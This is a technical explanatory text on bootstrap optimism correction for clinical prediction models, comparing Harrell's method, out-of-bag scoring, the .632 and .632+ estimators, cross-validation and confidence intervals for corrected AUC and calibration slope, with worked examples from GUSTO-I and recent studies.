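The nine extra predictors raise the apparent AUC by 0.013 but the corrected AUC by only 0.002. Someone who chose the larger model for its higher apparent AUC would collect nine more items of information for every patient with almost no improvement in corrected AUC.

These data also show why the number of bootstrap samples matters. For the eight-predictor model, the middle 95% of Takano and colleagues' 1,000 differences spanned 0.069, about seven times the average difference. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.018, so the standard error is about 0.0012 for an average of 200 differences and about 0.0008 for an average of 500. Noma and colleagues used 2,000 samples on the same data and got 0.810 for this model, where Takano and colleagues got 0.809. Random drawing and rounding could produce a gap of that size. These standard errors describe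 only the randomness of the resampling, and the uncertainty from studying only 2,188 patients is much larger.

### Why the final model uses all the patients

The correction needs no held-out patients, so the developers can fit the final model to every patient. Holding patients out makes the model worse. With 100 patients, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, a least-squares model has an expected error of 1.112 on new patients. Fitting it to 70 patients and keeping 30 for testing raises the error to 1.169. With 50 coefficients, the same split raises the error from 2.02 to 3.63.

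The test on the held-out patients is also imprecise. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* gives a range of about 0.05 either side of a true AUC of 0.8 for a test set with 100 events. A 30% test set from the GUSTO-I West region would have about 40 deaths, which widens the range to roughly 0.08 either side. The optimism in those data is only 0.01 to 0.02, so a split could not reliably detect it.

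Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues (2001), in *Internal validation of predictive models*, compared several versions of data splitting, cross-validation and bootstrapping on the full GUSTO-I data, which cover 40,830 patients and 2,851 deaths. They drew random samples of 572 to 9,165 patients, which gave 5 to 80 deaths per predictor for a model with eight predictors. In each sample they fitted a logistic regression and estimated its performance with each method. They then measured the model's actual performance on all the patients outside the sample.

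Splitting the data gave estimates that were too pessimistic and varied widely from sample to sample. Cross-validation that held out a tenth of the patients at a time had low bias and low variability but did not suit every performance measure. Bootstrapping gave stable estimates with low bias, and Steyerberg and colleagues recommended it for logistic regression.

Harrell was an author of that comparison, so it helps that others have reached similar conclusions. Austin and Steyerberg, in *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, used records of 16,237 patients admitted to hospital with heart failure, 5,181 of whom died within a year. They drew 1,000 samples at each of 20 sizes, from 157 to 3,135 patients, and fitted the same ten predictors every time. They tried three ways of estimating the AUC and compared each with the AUC in the remaining patients:

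- Bootstrap correction had the lowest mean squared error. From about 20 deaths per predictor, it differed very little from the AUC in the remaining patients.
- The apparent AUC was too high, but its mean squared error was still lower than that of the split-sample estimate. At 100 deaths per predictor it averaged 0.746, against 0.741 in the remaining patients.
- The split-sample estimate was too low and highly uncertain. The loss of accuracy from holding out half the patients was about the same as the loss from having half as many patients to begin with.

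Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) found the same in *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, using data closer to diagnosis, from Down syndrome screening in three British cities and from Scottish pregnancy records. Sample splitting, a single round of cross-validation and leave-one-out cross-validation were biased, less accurate than the alternatives, or both. Bootstrapping, repeated cross-validation and leave-pair-out cross-validation were unbiased and had similar errors. The case for the bootstrap over a single split is therefore strong, but its advantage over well-repeated cross-validation is small.

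A single split also makes it easy to cheat, even unintentionally. Collins and colleagues warn that developers who dislike the result can split the data again until they get a better one. They accept splitting when a model is too slow to refit hundreds of times, or when data-sharing rules prevent two datasets from being combined, provided both parts are very large.

### Shrinking predictions with the corrected calibration slope

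The same procedure corrects the calibration slope, and developers can use the corrected slope to improve the model as well as to judge it. An ordinary logistic regression always has an apparent slope of 1, so each new model has a slope of 1 on its own bootstrap sample. The corrected slope is therefore the average slope of the new models on the original patients.

If the corrected calibration slope is 0.8, the model's predictions are too extreme and should be about 80% as far apart on the log-odds scale. Collins and colleagues describe using this slope as a shrinkage factor. The developers multiply every coefficient except the intercept by 0.8, then re-estimate the intercept so that the average predicted risk matches the share of patients with the disease.

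Qi, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic value of bronchoalveolar lavage fluid cytokine and lymphocyte profiles*, built models to tell lung infections from other causes of lung shadowing in patients with lymphoma. One model uses two measurements from fluid washed out of the lung: interleukin-8 (IL-8, an inflammatory protein) and the percentage of one type of T cell. Its published IL-8 coefficient is 0.422 per 100 units, and its corrected calibration slope is 0.527. Under the published equation, a patient whose IL-8 is 500 units higher has about 8.2 times the odds of infection. Multiplying the coefficient by the slope lowers that to about 3.0 times.

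Shrinkage multiplies every patient's score by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the ranking or the AUC. It also can't fix a poor choice of predictors. A slope near 0.5 suggests that the study was too small for the model, and the shrunken model is still based on the same few patients.

### Why every step has to be repeated

*Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide for researchers, states that internal validation must follow all the steps of model development, including variable selection. The bootstrap can measure only the optimism it reproduces. Suppose developers choose six of 30 predictors by looking at the outcomes of all the patients, and then refit only the six coefficients in each bootstrap sample. Every new model starts with predictors that already suit the original patients, so it does well on those patients too. The difference between its two scores therefore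 reflects only the fitting of the coefficients.

The correction fails in the earlier example of 5,000 random features and 100 patients if the developers keep the 20 selected features fixed. Nearly every bootstrap model is then the same as the final one, as the models from the ten folds were. These models score an AUC of about 0.98 on both their own samples and the original patients, so the estimated optimism is about zero. The developers report a corrected AUC of 0.98 even though the features are random.

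Repeating the selection in every bootstrap sample would lower the corrected AUC, but only to about 0.84, because each new model is still scored partly on patients it was trained on. Repeating every step is therefore necessary, but it isn't always enough when the pipeline is very flexible.

Iba and colleagues' analysis of the GUSTO-I West region shows a more typical case. They built the model in seven ways from the same 17 candidate predictors, and repeated all selection and tuning in each of 2,000 bootstrap samples. One of the seven was backward selection, which starts with all the predictors and drops the least useful until those that remain are statistically significant. These are three of their results:

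| Model | Predictors in the final model | Apparent AUC | Corrected AUC | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight predictors chosen in advance | 8 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.009 |
| All 17 predictors | 17 | 0.832 | 0.811 | 0.021 |
| Backward selection from 17 | 7 | 0.824 | 0.806 | 0.018 |

The selected model has seven predictors, one fewer than the eight-predictor model, but twice the optimism. Its optimism is almost as high as the full model's because searching through 17 candidates overfits the data nearly as much as fitting all of them. A bootstrap that refitted only the seven chosen predictors would miss most of the optimism added by the search.

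In simulations by Iba and colleagues, the full procedure worked well with roughly ten or more events per candidate predictor. With three to five, the corrected AUC was often still too high. The largest errors were about 0.03 to 0.04 and occurred when half the patients had the outcome.

To repeat the pipeline, developers have to write it as a program, because a person can't make the same judgement calls 500 times. Rhodes describes a free software package for this in its manual, *Internal Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*. The user supplies a function that takes a dataset and returns a finished model, and the package runs it on every bootstrap sample. Rhodes specifies that the dataset should contain all the variables the developers considered, even those they later dropped.

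Some steps need extra care inside a bootstrap sample:

- **Tuning by cross-validation.** Copies of one patient can land in different folds and cause leakage, as with oversampling. Assigning folds by original patient prevents this.
- **Rare predictors.** If only one patient in the dataset has a certain condition, about 37% of the bootstrap samples will leave that patient out, and the model can't estimate a coefficient for the condition. Austin and Steyerberg removed liver cirrhosis from their model because only 0.74% of the patients had it and some of their samples contained none.
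- **Choices made by eye.** If the developers looked at a graph and decided to add a squared term, they have to replace that decision with a rule or count it as a step they couldn't repeat.

### A fixed pipeline and a repeated one

Two studies published in the autumn of 2026 differ in how much of the model building they repeated in each bootstrap sample. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, built a model to recognise acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung injury, in newborns on ventilators. They screened 23 candidate predictors, compared four predictor sets and six algorithms, and chose a random forest with six predictors. For the bootstrap correction they refitted this forest 500 times with the same predictors and settings, without repeating the screening or the choice of algorithm.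 Qi and colleagues started from 24 measurements of proteins and immune cells. In each of 1,000 bootstrap samples they again filled in missing data, selected predictors and fitted the logistic regression.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients used to build the model | 158 (74 with ARDS) | 107 (55 with infection) |
| Candidate predictors | 23 | 24 |
| Final model | Random forest, 6 predictors | Logistic regression, 2 predictors |
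| Steps repeated in each bootstrap sample | Fitting the forest | Missing data, selection and fitting |
| Apparent AUC | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| Optimism | 0.096 | 0.056 |
| Corrected AUC | 0.793 | 0.872 |
| Cross-validated AUC | 0.729 | 0.845 |

The two optimism figures can't be compared directly, because the diseases, predictors and algorithms all differ. The forest has the larger correction even though Zhang and colleagues repeated fewer steps, since a forest can fit its training patients much more closely than a logistic regression with two predictors can. Their 0.793 still isn't corrected for the optimism from choosing six predictors out of 23 and one combination out of 24. They report about 12 events per variable, counting only the six predictors they kept, but the figure is 3.2 when all 23 candidates are counted.

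Zhang and colleagues screened the predictors once on all 158 patients before cross-validating. This flaw affects both the corrected and the cross-validated AUC, so it doesn't explain why the corrected one is 0.064 higher. A likelier explanation is that the forest partly memorises its training patients, who make up most of the group that the bootstrap scores it on. Zhang and colleagues treated 0.729 as their main estimate, but said that none of their figures corrects for the full development process and that even 0.729 might be too high.

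Qi and colleagues also built a model from routine blood tests, and its results show how optimism depends on the number of candidate predictors. This model had only three candidates, all markers of inflammation, and its AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.980, about a ninth of the fall for the model that started from 24 candidates. The smaller patient group had 52 people, or about 17 per candidate for the blood-test model and about two per candidate for the other.

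Their procedure may not have covered every modeling choice. They also built a version of each model that included whether the patient was coughing up sputum, because this differed significantly between the two groups. They don't list that choice among the steps they repeated.

### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

TRIPOD is a checklist for reporting studies of prediction models. Under the 2015 version, researchers should report the type of model, every model-building procedure (including any selection of predictors), and the method of internal validation. TRIPOD+AI, which replaced it in 2024, covers both regression and machine learning and adds hyperparameter tuning to the steps researchers should report. They should also explain how they divided the data and give confidence intervals for the model's performance. TRIPOD+AI doesn't require any particular method of internal validation.

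Reviewers use PROBAST to judge whether a prediction study is likely to be biased. Under its 2019 guidance, they mark a study down if the developers did no internal validation, relied on a single random split, or left steps such as predictor selection out of their bootstrap or cross-validation. PROBAST+AI, the 2025 update, extends the tool to machine learning. It has separate questions about how the developers built the model and how they evaluated it, so a model can do well on one set and poorly on the other.

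A study can therefore meet the reporting standard and still have a biased estimate. Zhang and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI by stating which steps they had not repeated, but under PROBAST's guidance the omission would still count against their corrected AUC. Many papers report only that they corrected for optimism with 500 or 1,000 bootstrap samples. That description fits both the fixed pipeline and the repeated one, so readers need the list of repeated steps to know what the correction covers.

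## Out-of-bag scores and the .632 and .632+ estimators

Harrell's method scores each bootstrap model on all the original patients, including those it was trained on. A bootstrap sample leaves out only about 36.8% (1/e) of the patients, so the model has already been trained on the other 63.2%, or about 127 patients in a dataset of 200.

The overlap matters even more for the AUC, which compares pairs of patients. Both patients are in the new model's bootstrap sample in about 40% of pairs (0.632²), one is in 46.5%, and neither is in only 13.5% (0.368²). In the earlier example with five bootstrap samples, the new models had an average AUC of 0.86 on their own samples and 0.80 on the original patients. Suppose their AUC is only 0.70 on pairs with neither patient in the sample, and 0.78 on pairs with one. Their AUC on the original patients would then be about 0.40 × 0.86 + 0.465 × 0.78 + 0.135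 × 0.70 = 0.80, so the 0.80 in the example is compatible with an AUC of 0.70 on unseen patients.

Harrell's method subtracts one inflated score from another, so much of the inflation cancels with many patients, but not enough cancels in very small samples. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, simulated datasets of 14 cases and fitted a linear classifier with five predictors. On average, the true error rate was 18.4 percentage points above the apparent rate, but the bootstrap estimate of this optimism was only 10.3 points.

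### Scoring on the out-of-bag patients

The out-of-bag score avoids the overlap between training and test patients. The analyst builds a model on each bootstrap sample, as in Harrell's method, but scores it only on the patients left out of that sample, then averages the B scores. Both methods use the same B models, so the out-of-bag score needs no extra fitting.

The out-of-bag score is usually too pessimistic because each model learns from fewer different patients than the final one. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the patients, but Efron showed that the score is closer to that of cross-validation that trains on half of them. The repeated patients explain the difference. Suppose the "model" is just the average of a blood measurement with variance σ². If patient i appears kᵢ times in the bootstrap sample, the variance of the average is σ² × Σkᵢ²/n². The counts have a mean of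 1 and a variance of about 1, so kᵢ² averages about 2 and the variance is about 2σ²/n, the same as for an average over n/2 different patients.

*Predicting early neurological deterioration in acute branch atheromatous disease without reperfusion therapy* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an out-of-bag score for a model that uses boosted decision trees and five predictors to predict which stroke patients will get worse within a week. The model's AUC was 0.927 on the 260 training patients and 0.846 on 109 held-out patients. The mean out-of-bag AUC over 1,000 bootstrap samples was 0.855.

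Two features of the study bias the 0.855 in opposite directions, and nothing in the study shows which effect is larger. Zeng and colleagues drew only 260 patients at a time from the full 369, so each sample contained about 187 different people instead of the usual 233, which biases the score downward. They had also chosen the five predictors from dozens of candidates using 260 of the same patients, and they describe repeating the model fitting but not the choice of predictors, which biases the score upward.

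### The .632 estimator

The apparent score is too good and the out-of-bag score is usually too bad, so Efron proposed a weighted average of the two:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent score + 0.632 × out-of-bag score

With an apparent AUC of 0.85 and an out-of-bag AUC of 0.70, the estimate is 0.313 + 0.442 = 0.755.

The weights come from an argument about distance. A model tends to make more errors on patients who are unlike any it was trained on. Let Δ be the distance from a test patient to the most similar training patient, measured so that a new patient's average distance is 1/n. Then:

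- The apparent error describes patients at distance zero, because they are the training patients.
- The true error describes patients at an average distance of 1/n.
- The out-of-bag error describes patients at an average distance of about 1/(0.632n), because a bootstrap sample contains only 0.632n different people.

If the error rises linearly with distance Δ, as a + b × Δ, the true error is a + b/n and the out-of-bag error is a + b/(0.632n). Subtracting a from the out-of-bag error and multiplying by 0.632 gives b/n. The true error is therefore a + 0.632 × (out-of-bag error − a), which is the .632 formula.

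Least-squares regression offers a check on the weights. The table uses the earlier formulas with a noise variance of 1 and, following Efron's result, takes the error of a model built on half the patients as the out-of-bag error:

| Patients | Coefficients | Apparent error | Out-of-bag error (approximate) | .632 estimate | True error on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.990 | 1.020 | 1.009 | 1.010 |
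| 1,000 | 50 | 0.950 | 1.111 | 1.052 | 1.053 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.900 | 1.256 | 1.125 | 1.112 |

The .632 estimate is accurate when patients greatly outnumber coefficients, but not necessarily otherwise. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) covers studies in which the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. In that setting, the .632 estimate converges to an average of the apparent and out-of-bag results with the same fixed weights, which need not equal the true performance. Recruiting more patients doesn't remove the discrepancy if the number of predictors grows just as fast.

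Efron called the motivation for the estimator weak and recommended it only with caution, even though it did best in all five of his original experiments. These are his results for 14 cases and five predictors:

| Method | Average estimate of optimism (true value 18.4 points) | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 20.8 points |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 17.0 | 14.7 points |
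| Bootstrap differences, as in Harrell's method | 10.3 | 14.5 points |
| .632 estimator | 15.2 | 11.2 points |

Cross-validation was nearly right on average, but its estimates varied about two and a half times as much across datasets as those of the .632 estimator. The bootstrap differences varied little but were too small, and they tended to be largest when the actual optimism was smallest (correlation −0.58). The .632 estimator's correlation with the actual optimism was close to zero.

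### The .632+ estimator

The .632 formula fails when a model fits its training patients almost perfectly, because the apparent score contains no information but still gets 36.8% of the weight. If a classifier memorises its training patients and has only useless predictors, the apparent error is 0% and the out-of-bag error is 50%, so the .632 estimate is 31.6%. Efron and Tibshirani's *Improvements on Cross-Validation* (1997) therefore makes the weights depend on how badly the model overfits.

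To measure this, they needed a score for a model that has learned nothing. They called it the no-information error rate. It is the score the model would get if there were no connection between predictors and outcomes, and its value depends on the performance measure:

- **AUC:** 0.5.
- **Error rate:** p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the share of patients with the disease and q the share whom the model labels as diseased. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, it is 0.38.
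- **Brier score:** the average squared difference over all pairings of one patient's outcome with another's predicted risk. If 30% have the disease and the predicted risks average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2² = 0.25.

The relative overfitting rate R is the drop from the apparent to the out-of-bag score, as a share of the drop from the apparent to the no-information score:

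R = (out-of-bag − apparent) / (no-information − apparent)

It is 0 when the out-of-bag score is as good as the apparent one, and 1 when it is no better than chance. The weight and the estimate are

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × R)

.632+ estimate = (1 − w) × apparent + w × out-of-bag

With R = 0, w is 0.632 and the result is the .632 estimate. With R = 1, w is 1 and only the out-of-bag score counts. In the example:

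- R = (0.70 − 0.85) / (0.50 − 0.85) = 0.43
- w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × 0.43) = 0.75
- .632+ estimate = 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.737

The same model and patients therefore give five different AUCs, depending on the method:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Apparent | 0.85 |
| Harrell's correction | 0.79 |
| .632 | 0.755 |
| .632+ | 0.737 |
| Out-of-bag | 0.70 |

The formula for w comes from the same distance argument, with a curve instead of a straight line. Efron and Tibshirani assume that the error rises quickly with distance at first and then levels off at the no-information rate, since the model can't do worse than guessing even on a patient unlike any in the training data. Averaging this curve over the distances for new and out-of-bag patients gives exactly 0.632/(1 − 0.368R). They call the argument plausible but "not much more than that".

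In small samples the out-of-bag score can be worse than chance, which would push R above 1. Efron and Tibshirani then replace that score with the no-information score, so an out-of-bag AUC of 0.46, for example, becomes 0.5. This usually brings the estimate closer to the truth, but the estimate can then never be worse than chance, so it is too favourable on average when the predictors are useless.

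They tested the estimator in 24 experiments, most of them simulated, with several kinds of classifier and mostly between 14 and 100 training cases. In the median experiment, its typical error was about 22% smaller than that of leave-one-out cross-validation. This is partly because leaving out one case can flip a prediction from right to wrong, and averaging over many bootstrap samples smooths out these jumps. Repeating cross-validation also helps. In four experiments with a nearest-neighbour classifier, the typical error was 0.12 to 0.17 for leave-one-out, 0.11 to 0.14 for five-fold cross-validation repeated ten times, and 0.09 to 0.13 for .632+.

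### Eighty simulated scenarios

Efron and Tibshirani studied error rates, whereas clinical researchers mostly report AUCs from logistic regression. For these, the most thorough comparison of the three bootstrap methods is the simulation study by Iba and colleagues, who modelled their patients on the GUSTO-I West region data. They varied four things:

- events per candidate predictor: 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40
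- the share of patients with the event: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or 1/16
- the number of candidate predictors: 8 or 17
- the true coefficients: either all the predictors had some effect, or some had none and the others had weaker effects

This gives 80 scenarios, with datasets of 48 to 10,880 patients. For each scenario they generated 2,000 datasets and built models in seven ways: ordinary logistic regression, Firth's method (which reduces small-sample bias in the coefficients), ridge regression, the lasso, the elastic net (which combines ridge and lasso), and backward selection with two different stopping rules. They repeated all selection and tuning in each of 2,000 bootstrap samples per dataset, then compared the corrected AUCs with the model's AUC on 500,000 new simulated patients.

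With about ten or more events per predictor, all three methods worked well. With 20 or more, their biases were practically the same. The methods also agreed on the real GUSTO-I data, with corrected AUCs of 0.811, 0.811 and 0.810 for the ordinary model with 17 predictors.

The methods diverged in small samples. When half the patients had the event and there were three to five events per predictor, the apparent AUC was between 0.07 and 0.16 too high. The bootstrap methods removed most of this excess, but not all of it:

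| Candidate predictors | Share with the event | Events per predictor | Harrell and .632 | .632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/2 | 3 to 5 | 0.03 to 0.04 too high | between unbiased and 0.01 too low |
| 17 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.02 to 0.04 too high | less than 0.01 too low |
| 8 | 1/16 | 3 | up to 0.01 too high | up to 0.02 too low |
| 17 | 1/16 | 3 | less than 0.01 too high | less than 0.01 too low |

Backward selection based on statistical significance was an exception. When half the patients had the event and there were three events per predictor, Harrell's method was almost unbiased with 17 candidate predictors, and the .632+ estimate was about 0.02 too high with eight.

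The bias is smaller for rare events because the datasets are larger. With eight predictors and three events per predictor, a dataset has 24 events, which takes 48 patients if half have the event and 384 if one in 16 does. Many diagnostic studies resemble the 48-patient case, because researchers recruit similar numbers of people with and without the disease. One example is the lymphoma study by Qi and colleagues, where the AUC was 0.027 higher with Harrell's correction than with cross-validation. That gap is similar to the excess in these simulations, though we can't tell from a single study which estimate is closer to the truth.

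Although .632+ generally had less bias, it didn't always have a smaller total error, which combines bias with variation from dataset to dataset. With eight predictors, half the patients having the event and three to five events per predictor, its total error for ridge, lasso and elastic net was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two methods. An estimate that is 0.03 too high on average with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a total error of 0.058, which is less than the 0.08 of an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 0.08.

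The extra variation comes from R, which the analyst calculates from two noisy scores. Tuning adds more, because ten-fold cross-validation on 48 patients chooses very different penalties from one sample to the next. When Iba and colleagues tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation instead, total error fell for .632+ but rose for Harrell's method. They conclude that .632+ does relatively well in small samples except with these penalised models. They studied only the AUC, and all their predictors were modelled on one heart attack trial.

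### Comparisons with k-fold cross-validation

Studies that compare bootstrapping with k-fold cross-validation reach different conclusions, partly because they test different versions of each. Iparragirre, Barrio and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2019), in *On the optimism correction of the area under the receiver operating characteristic*, compared Harrell's correction with ten-fold cross-validation for logistic regression in 270 settings. A single round of cross-validation varied too much, but 20 rounds and the bootstrap both did well. They recommend either, and favour the bootstrap in the most difficult settings. In one of these, 500 patients had correlated predictors and about 50 had the disease:

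| Predictors | Bias, repeated cross-validation | Bias, Harrell | Typical error, repeated cross-validation | Typical error, Harrell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.015 | +0.001 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| 5 | +0.016 | +0.003 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| 8 | +0.016 | +0.011 | 0.040 | 0.045 |

The bootstrap had less bias but cross-validation had a smaller total error, so the preference for the bootstrap depends on caring more about bias than total error. Cross-validation's upward bias is also unexpected, since its models learn from fewer patients and should do slightly worse. Each fold held only about five diseased patients, which makes its AUC noisy, but noise alone doesn't raise an average. One possible cause is software that automatically replaces any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus its value.

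Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012), in *Estimating misclassification error*, firmly favour k-fold cross-validation, but they compare it with a bootstrap method that doesn't use out-of-bag scoring. That method draws a bootstrap sample first and then cross-validates within it, so copies of a test patient often end up in the training folds. In one setting with 50 patients and five predictors, the true error rate averaged 38.3%, while ordinary ten-fold cross-validation estimated 39.2% and the bootstrap version 27.5%. The result is evidence against testing on patients the model has seen, and Ounpraseuth and colleagues note that Efron and Tibshirani's out-of-bag scoring avoids this problem.

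They also cite a 2009 study by Kim in which .632+ with 50 bootstrap samples beat five repeats of ten-fold cross-validation for a pruned decision tree, although .632+ underestimated the error. For classifiers built from thousands of features, *Prediction error estimation* reports that ten-fold cross-validation, leave-one-out and .632+ were among the least biased methods for one simple type of classifier.

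## How uncertain a corrected score is

For the 17-predictor GUSTO-I model, Harrell's correction, .632 and .632+ gave AUCs within 0.001 of one another. All three could still be further than that from the true AUC, because they use the same 2,188 patients, and a different sample would have given a different corrected AUC. A reasonable 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.78 to 0.85, and its width is more than three times the optimism that the correction removed.

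A method for making 95% intervals works if, over repeated studies, 95% of its intervals contain the true value. The percentage that actually do is called the method's coverage. Noma and colleagues point out that papers that correct the AUC usually print an uncorrected interval next to it, even in leading medical journals.

### Resampling predictions or refitting models

The phrase "2,000 bootstrap samples" in a paper may refer to either of two different procedures. Simson, Dutta and Bui (2026) used the simpler one in *MS-MLB*. They built eight models to tell people with multiple sclerosis from healthy people by gene activity in the blood, and set aside 29 of their 144 participants for a final test. The best model had an AUC of 0.989 on those 29. They then drew 29 test participants with replacement 2,000 times, recalculating the AUC each time without changing anyone's prediction. The middle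 95% of the results ran from 0.947 to 1.000.

This procedure fits no new models, so it can't measure or correct for overfitting. It would put a narrow interval around an inflated score if it were run on the training participants. When it is run on people who played no part in development, the interval gives a fair idea of how much the score depends on who was in the test set. The interval can still be misleading if the test set is very small. If a model happens to rank all 29 people perfectly, every resample also has an AUC of 1, and the interval runs from 1.000 to 1.000.

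The interval also does not account for how the researchers chose the model. Simson and colleagues ranked the eight models on the same 29 people, using a score that combines the AUC with other measures. A support vector machine that had come first in nested cross-validation came sixth on this test set. The top-ranked model on the test set misclassified two of the nine healthy people, and an exact 95% interval for its true success rate on healthy people would run from 40% to 97%. Simson and colleagues call their AUC interval descriptive and say that it does not replace external validation.

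The other procedure refits the model on every bootstrap sample, as Harrell's correction does, so it estimates the optimism. An interval for the corrected score has to come from the variation in the refitted models' scores, and researchers have proposed several ways to calculate it.

### Location-shifted and two-stage intervals

Noma and colleagues proposed two intervals that work with Harrell's, the .632 or the .632+ correction. The location-shifted interval uses only numbers the correction has already produced. The analyst scores each bootstrap model on the sample it was fitted to, finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those scores, and subtracts the estimated optimism from both. For the 17-predictor GUSTO-I model, the percentiles were 0.803 and 0.874 and the optimism was 0.021, so the interval is 0.782 to 0.853.

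This treats the optimism as a known number, but it is an estimate that varies from sample to sample, so the interval is too narrow in small studies. The interval also tends to be too high. A model refitted to a bootstrap sample overfits data that already contain the original sample's noise, so its score on that sample is on average better than the original apparent score. In the GUSTO-I example, the interval extends 0.042 above the corrected AUC of 0.811 but only 0.029 below it.

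The two-stage interval allows for the uncertainty in the optimism by repeating the whole correction:

1. Draw an outer bootstrap sample from the original patients.
2. Run Harrell's correction on it as if it were the original dataset, drawing inner bootstrap samples from the outer one.
3. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected scores.

With 2,000 samples at both levels, this takes four million model fits. Noma and colleagues found that 100 or 200 inner samples give almost the same limits, but they recommend at least 1,000 outer samples. That still means about 100,000 fits, which would take 28 hours at one second each, or more than two months at one minute each.

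In their simulations of the AUC, both intervals did much better than the uncorrected ones. Coverage was near 95% for the location-shifted interval when the EPV was 10 or more, and for the two-stage interval in nearly all settings with an EPV of 3 or more. At an EPV of 1, only the two-stage interval based on .632+ still had good coverage. Published papers usually report DeLong's interval, which treats the model as fixed and is centred on the apparent AUC. Its coverage was often well below 95%.

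### Harrell's asymmetric limits

Harrell (2025), in *Bootstrap Confidence Limits for Bootstrap Overfitting-Corrected Model Performance*, looked for an interval that needs no extra fitting but does better than the location-shifted one in small samples. For each bootstrap sample b, it combines the two scores that the correction already uses:

V_b = boot_b − 1.25 × orig_b

Here boot_b is the new model's score on its own sample and orig_b its score on the original patients. The analyst calculates one standard deviation from the values of V_b above their average and another from those below it. The limits are

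- lower limit = corrected score − 1.96 × upper standard deviation
- upper limit = corrected score + 1.96 × lower standard deviation

Using two standard deviations allows the interval to be longer on one side. The standard deviation of the high bootstrap scores sets the lower limit, because a bootstrap sample that makes the score look unusually good suggests that the corrected score may be too high. The standard deviation of the low scores sets the upper limit.

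Harrell chose this rule from 27 candidates by testing them on 5,000 simulated datasets. Each had 200 patients and 15 predictors, only one of which was related to the outcome. The simulation compares each interval with the true performance of the model built from that dataset:

| Measure | Coverage, location-shifted | Coverage, Harrell's limits |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 65% | 85% |
| Brier score | 70% | 95% |
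| Calibration slope | 0% | 96% |

One concern is that Harrell tuned the number 1.25 to a single simulated design. Picking the best of 27 rules should also make that rule look better than it is, but with 5,000 datasets this effect is tiny. The coverage for the AUC is still too low, partly because the correction left some optimism behind. The corrected AUC averaged 0.713 and the true one 0.702, and most of the intervals that missed the true value lay entirely above it.

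The location-shifted interval for the calibration slope has zero coverage because it has no width. The apparent slope is always 1, so every percentile is 1, and subtracting the optimism leaves both ends of the interval equal to the corrected slope.

### Which performance the interval describes

In November 2026, Takano and colleagues showed that this problem also affects intervals other than the location-shifted one. A 95% interval has to allow for the error in the corrected score, which is the corrected score minus the true performance. The size of that error depends on which true performance the researchers want to estimate.

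Procedure performance is a fixed number, so the error in estimating it varies only because the corrected score varies between samples. The two-stage bootstrap simulates that variation, so its interval suits procedure performance. Final-model performance also varies between samples, because each sample produces a different model. An interval for it has to reflect how the difference between the corrected score and final-model performance varies.

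For the AUC, the mismatch usually matters little in large samples. If the logistic model has the right form, its coefficients settle near the values that give the highest possible AUC, and small changes around a maximum barely alter the result. All the models that the procedure might produce then have nearly the same AUC, so the procedure's performance almost equals the final model's. This explains why Noma and colleagues, who tested only the AUC, found good coverage. The same reasoning applies to the Brier score.

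The calibration slope isn't protected in this way. If a coefficient is estimated 20% too large, the model's predictions are 20% too far apart on the log-odds scale, and the slope on new patients drops accordingly.

### The nested error bootstrap

To get an interval for final-model performance, Takano and colleagues imitate the error directly. As in Harrell's method, the original patients stand in for the population, so the analyst can see how far each corrected score is from the "true" one:

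```
corrected = Harrell-corrected score of the final model

repeat 1,000 times:
    draw n patients with replacement from the original n
    run the whole pipeline on them to build a new model
    corrected_b = Harrell-corrected score of the new model,
                  using 100 inner samples of the drawn patients
    actual_b    = score of the new model on the original n patients
    error_b     = corrected_b - actual_b

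interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of (corrected - error_b)
```

Takano and colleagues call this the nested error bootstrap. In the earlier example, the apparent AUC was 0.85, the optimism was 0.06 and the corrected AUC was 0.79. Suppose a new model has an AUC of 0.87 on its own sample, an estimated optimism of 0.07 from the inner samples, and an AUC of 0.81 on the original patients. Its corrected AUC is 0.80, which is 0.01 too low. If the final model's corrected AUC were also 0.01 too low, the true value would be 0.80, so this sample contributes 0.80 to the interval.

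The inner samples serve only to estimate each new model's optimism. Takano and colleagues' cheaper version, the optimism error bootstrap, uses the original estimate of 0.06 every time. The formula then shrinks to

apparent score − (boot_b − orig_b)

which is 0.85 − (0.87 − 0.81) = 0.79 for the same sample. Anyone who has run Harrell's correction already has these differences. Their average gives the corrected score, and their percentiles give the interval. Other researchers had used the same calculation before, but without showing which kind of performance it describes.

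Takano and colleagues applied the methods to the 17-predictor GUSTO-I model, with a corrected AUC of 0.811 and a corrected slope of 0.901:

| Method | Model fits | 95% interval, AUC | 95% interval, calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-shifted | about 1,000 | 0.785 to 0.856 | 0.901 to 0.901 |
| Two-stage | about 100,000 | 0.783 to 0.856 | 0.877 to 0.924 |
| Optimism error bootstrap | about 1,000 | 0.777 to 0.845 | 0.763 to 1.053 |
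| Nested error bootstrap | about 100,000 | 0.776 to 0.848 | 0.755 to 1.053 |

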